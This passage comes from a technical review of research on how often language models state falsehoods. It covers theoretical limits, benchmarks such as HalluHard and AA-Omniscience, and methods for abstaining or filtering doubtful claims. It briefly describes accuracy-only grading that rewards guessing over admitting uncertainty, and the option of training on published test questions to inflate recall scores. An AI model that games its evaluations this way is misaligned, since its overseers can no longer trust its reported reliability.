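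The 40% figure doesn't carry over to other designs. The same late repetition made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and early repetition reduced their hallucinations by only 8–10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots than T5 is, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to how repetition would affect them, if such small models are a guide at all. Repetition also doesn't give a model any new information. It makes the model more likely to bring up facts it has learned well, and Miao and Kearns warn that a model could focus too heavily on the repeated examples.

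### Errors without calibration

If some miscalibration reduces errors, a badly miscalibrated model might avoid them altogether. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this depends on whether the model ever goes beyond its training data. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability that it gives to statements absent from those data. Under two assumptions, nearly all of that probability falls on errors:

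- True statements are very rare among the statements that the model has not seen.
- Given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

If at most one unseen statement in a million is true, and nothing distinguishes the true ones, then any unseen statement the model generates has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Therefore, with 99% probability, errors make up at least 99.99% of the innovation rate. The proof does not depend on calibration or corpus size. Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the corpus grows, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that keeps generating unseen statements.

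Their definition of a "fact," however, is any statement that can occur in the source of the training data. If a model trained on samples of Wikipedia generates a true statement that can't be found there, it counts as a hallucination. Their main experiment has a similar limitation. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews, then asked a human and four language models whether each generated text was a review. The innovation rate closely tracked the share of texts that the judges rejected, but the judges' answers only measure whether a text resembles a review, not whether it is true.

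The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is also wrong for anything that follows rules. A calculator routinely outputs correct sums that nobody has written down before. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) points out that scientific discovery would be practically impossible if the assumption held. The paper replaces it with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. A model produces one falsehood for each discovery if half the statements it proposes from the frontier are true, and nine if a tenth are true.

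Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with required properties and changes to DNA sequences with required effects. They tested the models on results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. In both fields, models trained on data with more one-off facts made more discoveries. A developer who removes rare facts to prevent errors may therefore also lose correct new answers.

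### Information missing from the prompt

Sometimes only the user knows the missing information. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Their theory does not cover such cases because they define errors by the prompt and response alone.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task as a prompt X, a target answer Y, and context that is relevant to Y but absent from X. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the answer in bits, so eight equally likely answers have an entropy of 3 bits. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which the prompt reduces that uncertainty. Majumdar defines the task's *reliability ceiling* as I(X;Y)/H(Y), the share of the uncertainty that the prompt removes.

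For example, suppose a manufacturer sells eight power cables and customers need each of them equally often. Customers name their appliance, which narrows the choice to two cables, but forget to give its year of manufacture, which decides between them. The prompt supplies 2 of the 3 bits, so the ceiling is two thirds. No model can supply more, however large it is, because its output depends on the right answer only through the prompt, and processing a message cannot add information about its subject. (Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.)

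The distance between the ceiling and 1 has two parts. More context can close the *resolvable gap*. In the cable example this gap is one third, and a customer closes it by adding the year. Context cannot reduce the *subjective gap*, because the "right" answer depends on taste or judgement and has no fixed value. Majumdar proves that extra context, from the user or a search, never raises the ceiling by more than the resolvable gap. Tasks therefore fall into three classes.

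| Class | What is missing | Majumdar's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | Nothing | Arithmetic, formal proofs, completely specified code |
| Ideally verifiable | Context that someone could in principle supply | Factual questions, ambiguously specified code, medical diagnosis |
| Unverifiable | A fixed right answer | Creative writing, open-ended advice |

"Verifiable" here means that the full context determines the answer, even if no one can check it. For example, a patient can have a definite illness that no available test reveals. In the last class, the subjective gap limits how well a model can please people but not how truthful it can be, because a poem can disappoint its reader without stating anything false.

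### Whether mutual information measures correctness

Majumdar treats the mutual information between a model's output and the target, divided by H(Y), as the model's reliability. But mutual information measures how well someone could work out the target from the output, and the output can be false all the same. Consider three systems that answer the cable customers:

- One picks at random between the two cables that might fit, and is wrong half the time.
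- One has its catalogue entries shifted by a row, so it always names a cable for the next appliance on the list, and is wrong every time.
- One replies that the first cable fits appliances made before 2020 and the second fits later ones, and is never wrong.

Each output identifies the customer's appliance but gives no information about its year, so all three systems score two thirds, even though their error rates are 50%, 100% and 0%. The measure can also give a low score to an accurate system. If 99% of customers needed the same cable and the prompt contained no clue about who needed a different one, the ceiling would be zero, yet a system that always named the common cable would be right 99% of the time.

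If the ceiling is below 1, the same prompt has different right answers on different occasions, so a system that must name a single answer cannot be right every time. The ceiling doesn't determine how often the system will be wrong. Majumdar derives a separate lower limit on the probability of failure, but it is informative only for tasks with long, unpredictable outputs and little tolerance for variation. For the eight cables, that limit is zero, even though a system that has to name one cable will fail at least half the time. A system that is allowed to ask for the year, or to give a conditional answer as the third one does, never has to state a falsehood.

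The ceiling also depends on what counts as the same answer. Many different programs can meet the same specification, so the specification doesn't determine the exact code. Majumdar gets a ceiling of 1 for such coding tasks by treating all programs that pass the same tests as equivalent. Factual answers similarly require deciding which wordings are equivalent, which is harder for a long answer with many claims.

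Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe the ceiling directly, and offers benchmark scores as indirect evidence. The best scores on most writing tests have levelled off well below the maximum, while on the mathematics tests where scores have levelled off, they did so near 100%. That pattern fits the theory, but writing scores could also level off because the graders disagree or the scoring is crude.

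Facts missing from the training data fit awkwardly into this framework. Adam Kalai has only one birthday, so the question fully determines the answer, and the ceiling should be 1 even for a model that has never seen the date. Majumdar avoids this problem by counting missing knowledge of the world as part of the missing context. But the ceiling then depends on what a particular model has learned as well as on the task.

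## How often current models are wrong

Models that can solve research problems in physics still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Google DeepMind released a test of such questions on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes its 544 short prompts, some of which include an image. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them, and in another it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

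The prompts in Humanity's First Exam come in 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers ran every prompt six times on 18 models, without web search or code. They then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four prompts in a family four times.

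The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and each solved every family at least once. But they got all 16 answers right in only 80.5% to 92.4% of families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of single attempts right and all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got all 16 right in 73.7% of families, and the weakest model did so in 18.6%.

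### Errors that cluster

Astra's errors are concentrated in a few families, which it gets wrong repeatedly but not on every attempt. If its errors were independent, its 97.8% accuracy would give it a 70% chance of getting all 16 answers in a set right (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It did so in 92.4% of sets. Its 2.2% error rate means 0.35 errors per set on average, so the 7.6% of sets that contain any errors must average between four and five errors each.

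Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy per attempt can fail most multi-step tasks. At Astra's error rate, if errors were independent, it would fail more than half of tasks once they reached 32 steps. When errors are clustered, the number of steps is a poor guide to failure, because Astra could go much longer without a mistake on steps it handles well but fail almost at once on a task that depends on one of its weak spots.

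Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of all wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts contain an image. Rojas attributes 31% of wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions and paths, and another 23% to miscounted objects. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that models had already failed, so the exam does not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. They kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also required that the failure look absurd. A random sample of easy questions would almost certainly produce fewer errors. People found the questions easy but not trivial. At least three of four human raters answered each seed prompt correctly, but the raters' average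 accuracy was 90.8%, below that of the best models.

Some failures on the exam aren't factual errors. Fifty-two of the prompts test whether a model follows strict instructions, such as formatting rules, which it can break without stating anything false.

### Recalling facts without tools

A model can count mugs by looking at the picture, but it can only recall an obscure legal ruling if it learned about it in training. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of this kind of recall, in which models answer without search tools or supporting documents. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. The testing company behind it keeps the results up to date on a web page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which gives three main figures:

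- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as correct ones scores zero.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which includes wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions.

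The hallucination rate measures how often a model states something false, instead of declining to answer, when it fails to give the right answer. Its denominator excludes correct answers, so it differs from the share of all answers that are wrong, although people often confuse the two. Three invented models, each given 100 questions, show how much the two measures can differ.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
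|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 50 | 17% | 20% |
| B | 85 | 10 | 5 | 67% | 11% |
| C | 5 | 5 | 90 | 5% | 50% |

Models A and B make the same number of errors. B has a much higher hallucination rate only because it correctly answers 45 questions on which A abstains. C has the lowest hallucination rate of the three, but about half of the answers it gives are wrong.

Real models differ in similar ways. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the questions it failed to get right, but only about 13% of the answers it gave, excluding partly correct ones. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is next at 8%. A model that can answer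 few questions correctly can still have a low rate if it usually declines to answer the others.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports the Google figure as a rate "on factual questions", as if Carbon got 4.2% of all questions wrong. Voss also implies that Carbon answered at least 45% of them correctly. If so, Carbon gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions and at most about 5% of the questions it answered.

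Models have improved a great deal on this test. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question incorrectly than correctly. Scores are hard to compare over time, however, because the company removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026, and most models' net scores fell although the models had not changed. A test that drops its easy questions will keep producing errors even as models get better, so its error rate doesn't measure how close models are to zero error on the questions people usually ask.

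Developers could also train a model on the questions that Artificial Analysis has published, which would make its recall look better than it is. There is little sign of this so far, as net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

### Long answers with sources

Short questions with one right answer are simple to grade, but people also use chatbots for long conversations about specialised subjects. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions about law, academic research, medical guidelines and coding. Each conversation had three turns, with a second language model asking a follow-up question after each of the first two answers. The model under test had to cite a source for each factual claim.

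A third model then acted as judge. It looked up the cited sources, read the full text where it could, and checked up to five claims from each answer. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or if the source did not contain what the model attributed to it, so even a true claim counted as a hallucination if its citation was wrong. For coding, the judge looked for software packages and functions that don't exist, and a single one failed the whole answer. To save money, the researchers used only 100 questions from each of the other three fields.

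The table covers the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search. It shows the percentage of claims that failed or, for coding, the percentage of whole answers that failed.

| Field | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
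| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search helped a lot in research and medicine, but Opus did slightly worse at coding with search, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse at law. The averages are hard to interpret because they combine a rate per claim with a rate per answer. Most of the remaining failures in the first three fields are claims that the cited source doesn't support, rather than references to sources that don't exist.

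Errors also carried over between turns. In the fields that required citations, models hallucinated more in later turns, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. The models improved at coding as the conversation went on, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

Fan and colleagues also separately tested models on 350 short questions, some about obscure facts and others about things that don't exist. Models often abstained when asked about an invented artwork or paper, but were more likely to guess about an obscure real one. The researchers suspect that a real but little-known paper leaves traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. This would help explain why rare facts cause so many errors, since a model may have learned something about the subject but not the answer.

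HalluHard's rates are far higher than those on older tests. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models hallucinated at a rate of only about 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, even without web search. On HalluHard, the standard GPT-5 model's rate was 71.8%. Both figures can be right because the tests differ in their topics, citation requirements and judges. A hallucination rate therefore has a definite meaning only for a specified set of questions.

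The models in the table are also about a year old, and current ones probably do better. The judge can be wrong too. Its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched those of two human annotators 87.9% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. That comparison covered only about 120 claims from ten answers, all about academic research. If the judge wrongly rejects one sound claim in twenty, a flawless model will appear to have a 5% error rate.

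### The same questions every day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some were simple factual questions, and others concerned disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff scored the answers themselves on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

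The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. This is encouraging, because an earlier trial mentioned in Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* found dozens of major errors when chatbots assessed false claims. But some chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. In a handful of cases, a chatbot gave clearly inconsistent answers on different days or to different wordings of the same question.

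Asking 22 questions on each of 70 days would produce 1,540 answers per chatbot. That is a large sample for measuring consistency on those questions, but 22 questions are too few to predict much about how a chatbot will do on a new one.

The outdated answers also show that a chatbot can lose finite-set zero even if neither it nor the list of questions changes. Suppose a chatbot answers every question on a list correctly in September, and in October the government changes a benefit rate that the list asks about. The chatbot's answer to that question is now wrong. For facts like these, a finding of zero error needs a date, and someone has to repeat the test whenever the facts change.

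### Testing every case up to a limit

Arithmetic doesn't go out of date, and a tester can generate every problem up to a given size, as Sato did to find the zero-error horizon (the largest size without a mistake). Besides the horizon of 126 for multiplication described earlier, Sato measured three others for GPT-5.2 in January 2026:

- For parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones, the horizon was 4. The model got all 30 strings of up to four digits right, but said that 11000 has an odd number of ones.
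- For balanced brackets, where every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, it was 10. The model then accepted a string of eleven brackets, which can't balance because eleven is odd.
- For graph colouring, it was 4. The task is to find the smallest number of colours that keeps linked points in a network from sharing one. For a network of five points the model answered three when two were enough.

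These numbers describe one model on one set of prompts, with no tools. The multiplication prompt restricted the output to the integer, so the model could not write out its working. Sato notes that a model with a calculator could have an unlimited horizon for multiplication, though it might still make mistakes by not using the calculator or by misusing the result. On the bracket problem, the version of GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's website still often got a similar string wrong, even though it reasons before answering. Newer models may well have longer horizons, but the results from *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that they still make elementary mistakes, mostly on questions involving pictures.

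The horizon can show differences between models that accuracy does not. Two of the Qwen models in Sato's study both got 98.6% of the products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. A third model was more accurate than a smaller one (79.3% against 75.9%) but had a shorter horizon (15 against 20). A single error on a small problem is enough to cut the horizon short. Sato considers this sensitivity useful in a warning signal, but it also makes the horizon a poor measure of general ability.

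Of these tests, only Sato's can establish finite-set zero for a range of problems, because it checks every problem in the range. *Humanity's First Exam* comes close for its own prompts, but a model that samples its answers could answer correctly 16 times and fail on the seventeenth attempt, so a perfect score would show only observed zero. One genuine error is enough to rule out zero error on a list, and universal zero for any system that has to answer the question. Tests are therefore much better at disproving zero error than at proving it, and an error-free result on a sample only limits how high the error rate can be.

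Checking every case soon becomes impractical as the inputs get longer. There are 30 strings of zeros and ones with up to four digits, but more than two billion with up to thirty. Most factual questions can't be checked this way at all, because nobody can list every question about history or medicine, or sort them by size.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Even a single failure proves something only if the answer key is right. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) contains 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and write programs, got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. With only one answer counted as wrong, a single mistake in the key could decide whether the model's score is perfect. (One error in fifty problems is also compatible with a true error rate anywhere from below 0.1%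 to about 10%.)

In other physics tests, faulty questions and answers account for most of the apparent errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. The grading had rejected a model's answer in 98 cases. The reviewers attributed 86 of these to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. They also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test on the physics of solids and liquids. They corrected 29 of these and excluded the other.

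| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 53% | 21% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 39% | 13% |

These rates are averages over four attempts per question. The first correction may understate the model's error rate, because the reviewers looked only at answers that the grading had rejected and would have missed any question on which the model and the key made the same mistake. Leaving out questions that a model failed also raises its score automatically. But even if the true error rate is somewhat above 21%, more than half of what looked like the model's errors had another cause.

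Tests of simple facts have the same problem on a smaller scale. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of the reference answers in SimpleQA are wrong, so a model that answered every question truthfully would score about 97%. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1%, and wrong reference answers could account for more than half of its apparent errors. As models approach zero error, mistakes in the test will make up a growing share of their apparent errors.

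## Avoiding errors by declining to answer

A system that is allowed to abstain can avoid all factual errors by never answering. Computability theory limits only how many questions it can answer without error. In practice, the main concern is how many correct answers the system has to withhold for each error it avoids.

### The price of a lower error rate

Suppose a calibrated model generates an answer to each of 100 questions. It gives 50 of the answers a 95% chance of being right, 30 of them a 70% chance and 20 of them a 30% chance (these numbers are invented). The table shows the expected results when the system withholds answers below a chosen confidence.

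| Answers given | Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 74.5 | 25.5 | 26% |
| Confidence of 70% or more | 80% | 68.5 | 11.5 | 14% |
| Confidence of 95% or more | 50% | 47.5 | 2.5 | 5% |
| Confidence above 95% | 0% | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

Withholding the 20 least certain answers avoids 14 errors and loses only 6 correct answers. Withholding the next 30 avoids 9 errors but loses 21 correct answers. The system can avoid the last 2.5 errors only by also withholding the remaining 47.5 correct answers, because it is no more confident in those than in the wrong ones. A confidence threshold can eliminate all errors and still leave some questions answered only if some correct answers have higher confidence than every wrong one.

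### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a stranger's birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining never has the highest expected score under such grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

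Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

Developers use these scores to choose between training methods and between versions of a model, so a change that reduces errors can appear to make a model worse. Kalai and colleagues showed this with four models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. With this check, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got about 9% of all questions wrong instead of 28%, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. The other three models also made fewer errors and lost accuracy, so all four would have dropped on a leaderboard that ranks models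 by accuracy.

### A penalty that sets the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, the grader gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for an error. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

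This is positive when q is greater than t, so answering then beats abstaining. When q is below t, abstaining is better.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score for an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −19 |

(The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) The penalty grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 1. Demanding zero error is equivalent to setting an infinite penalty, so a model should then answer only if it cannot be wrong.

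Penalizing wrong answers reverses the ranking of the two OpenAI models compared in the first section. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores 24 points and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong load limit for a lift does more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore want graders to state the penalty in the prompt, as some human exams do, so that the same model can guess when errors are harmless and abstain otherwise. All four models in their experiment abstained more often when the prompt stated a higher threshold, but they were still badly overconfident. Without the consistency check, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if it had abstained on every question.

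Evaluations have only partly adopted penalties for wrong answers. The net score on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. The company's Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations. According to Raschka, who writes about language models, version 5.0 of the index gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the total weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for the "non-hallucination rate".

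With those two weights, a model's total can fall when it answers correctly instead of abstaining, if the index simply adds the weighted percentages. If a model has 79 correct answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions, turning one abstention into a correct answer adds 0.1 points for accuracy. But the hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so it rises from 12/21 to 12/20, which subtracts 0.14 points.

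### Training models to follow a threshold

Researchers at ByteDance have trained a model to follow whatever confidence threshold the prompt states. In an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, the trained model made errors about equally often at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces that failure to a step in the training arithmetic.

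The earlier method samples several answers to a question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are right and two are wrong, a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answers a reward of 1 and the wrong ones −1. A threshold of 0.9 gives them 1 and −9. The scores are the same in both cases, +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, so the heavier penalty has no effect.

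He and colleagues removed the division. To keep the largest penalties from destabilising training, they also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, which doesn't change the confidence level above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The threshold therefore gave real control over the trade-off between answering and accuracy, but 81% is below the minimum of 90% that a model would reach at a threshold of 0.9 if it estimated its chances of being right accurately and followed the rule. The model had only 4 billion parameters, and a larger one might come closer.

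A separate component can also decide which answers to release. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a "selector" to estimate whether an answer from Qwen3-14B was correct. They compared it with a filter based on the original model's confidence, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. On trivia questions, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of released answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. For every 1,000 questions, errors stayed at about 45, while correct answers rose from about 156 to about 264. Better confidence estimates can therefore let a system answer more questions with a lower error rate.

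The improvement depended on the questions. On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, the selector still did better than the filter but scored lower than a system that always abstains. Terven and colleagues had adjusted the selector's confidence estimates on the trivia questions and did not readjust them for NQ-Open. They also tried training the answering model itself, but this did not produce consistent gains.

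Models often answer despite some internal sign that they should abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model produced any text, they compared its preference for starting an answer with its preference for a phrase such as "I don't know". Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, this comparison correctly distinguished them about 81% of the time. Yet on average the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components in the earlier layers pushed towards answering, while later components pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly to outweigh them.

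A small classifier trained on the activity of those components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. Some errors therefore come from poor use of information the models already have.

More knowledge can make it harder for a model to decide when to decline. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in that language, whereas a model with a little knowledge of it has to judge each question separately.

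### Errors that come with high confidence

A threshold only stops errors that come with low confidence. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a gate that blocks an answer if its combined score on three signals is too low:

- whether three sampled answers agree
- whether the answer stays similar when the question is reworded
- how many of the answer's words appear in the text supplied with the question

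In ten of the test questions, two supplied sources contradicted each other and the model was supposed to abstain. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, each got an answer past the gate on seven of them. They had picked one source and repeated what it said, so the answers were consistent, stable and full of words from the text. (Hintsanen counts any answer to such a question as a hallucination, even if the chosen source happens to be right.)

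A plain instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient caught all of these cases, but it also made each model decline one of the ten questions that the text did answer. With the instruction and the gate together, neither model answered any question it should have declined in this small test of 50 questions in total, but each still declined one it could have answered. The instruction could work because the contradiction was in the prompt. A model that has learned a misconception in training has no such contradiction to detect, and a consistency check won't flag an error that the model repeats every time.

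### Deleting doubtful claims

In a long answer, a system can withhold single claims and keep the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a method that does this with a statistical guarantee. It comes from conformal prediction, a technique for limiting the error rate of any predictor without knowing how the predictor works. The method has five steps:

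1. A language model splits each of n sample answers into separate claims, and a scoring method rates each claim. The most useful score in their tests counts how many of five fresh answers to the same prompt contain the claim.
2. People label every claim as acceptable or not.
3. For each sample answer, a program finds the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are acceptable.
4. The program sorts these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated share of answers with any false claim.
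5. In each new answer, the system deletes every claim that scores below this cut-off and merges the others into a text.

The guarantee assumes that the new question comes from the same source as the n sample questions. The cut-off that its answer needs is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. With 99 samples and α = 10%, the method uses the 90th cut-off. There is a 90% probability that the new answer needs a cut-off no higher than this, in which case every remaining claim is true.

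The same arithmetic limits how low the error level α can usefully be set. With 99 labelled answers and α = 1%, the method has to use the 99th and strictest cut-off. With α = 0.5%, it would need a 100th, which doesn't exist, so it can keep the guarantee only by deleting everything. In general, the lowest useful error level with n labelled answers is 1/(n + 1). That is about 2% with 50 labelled answers, and reaching one in a million would take about a million. More labelled answers lower the limit, but no finite number brings it to zero.

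Confident errors can leave answers empty well before that. At the floor, the worst sample answer alone determines the cut-off. If that answer contains a falsehood with the highest possible score, the cut-off removes every claim from any new answer.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Filtering raised the share of short biographies free of unacceptable claims from about 25% to about 80%, and kept around half of the claims. Removing a quarter of the claims from answers to search queries raised the share of fully acceptable answers by about 15 percentage points, as did removing a tenth from answers to mathematics problems. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter deleted the date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept the description of his career.

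### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average over questions like those in the sample. Suppose 90% of questions are easy and 10% are hard, and filtered answers contain an error 2% of the time on easy questions and 80% of the time on hard ones. The overall error rate is 9.8%, which satisfies a 10% limit, but someone who asks only hard questions gets an answer with an error 80% of the time. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for separate groups of prompts.

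The figure is also an average over possible samples. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 prompts into halves, setting the cut-off on one half and testing it on the other, the share of fully acceptable answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. An answer counts as "acceptable" if the labellers accept it, so a misconception they share will pass the filter.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on systems that receive reference documents along with the question. It found that the guarantee failed when new questions differed from the sample or distracting material was present. At strict error levels, many outputs were empty or uninformative.

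The usual measure hides this problem because it counts an empty answer as correct. If 60 of 100 answers are empty and 10 of the other 40 contain a falsehood, the method scores 90% on factuality, but a quarter of the non-empty answers contain one. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how many answers are non-empty and how many of those are fully correct. Encouragingly, small models that check whether the reference text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

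*IntroConformal* (2026) applies the method to image descriptions but limits a different quantity, the expected share of false claims among those kept. It again counts an empty answer as free of error. Limiting the share of false claims is a weaker guarantee than limiting the share of flawed answers. If every answer has ten claims and one of them is false, only 10% of the claims are false, but every answer is flawed.

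Reasoning is harder to filter, because deleting one step of a proof can leave the next without a basis. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) maps the dependencies between steps and keeps a step only together with those it needs. This requires a correct map, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that one may not be available in practice. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers sampling towards whole answers whose claims score well, instead of deleting claims. It kept to the desired error level and gave more useful answers than filtering did, especially when claims depended on each other. But it can do little when the model gives almost no probability to high-scoring answers.

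### How much a cautious generator leaves out

Caution can also narrow the range of a model's outputs. Theorists study this effect in "language generation in the limit", the setting introduced earlier in which an algorithm sees valid strings from an unknown language and must produce new ones.

In a small invented example of this conflict, the strings are whole numbers, and the unknown language is either all of them or all the even numbers plus the odd numbers up to some limit. An algorithm that outputs only even numbers never makes an error, but it misses half the language if the language contains every number. An algorithm that outputs a new odd number may make an error, because that number may be above the limit. If the examples so far include odd numbers up to 99, the limit could be 99 or there could be none, and no finite set of examples is enough to tell whether there is a limit.

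Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved that for any countable collection of possible languages (one that fits in a numbered list), some algorithm makes only finitely many errors and keeps producing new valid strings for ever. For some collections, however, their algorithm's outputs make up a share of the language that shrinks to zero. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work and a 2025 paper by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data either produces invalid outputs or fails to produce the full range of valid ones.

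The loss can be smaller than with that first algorithm. As *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* recounts, Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that, for every countable collection of languages, covers at least half of the language in the long run. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the examples may include the other half and the rules forbid repeating them.

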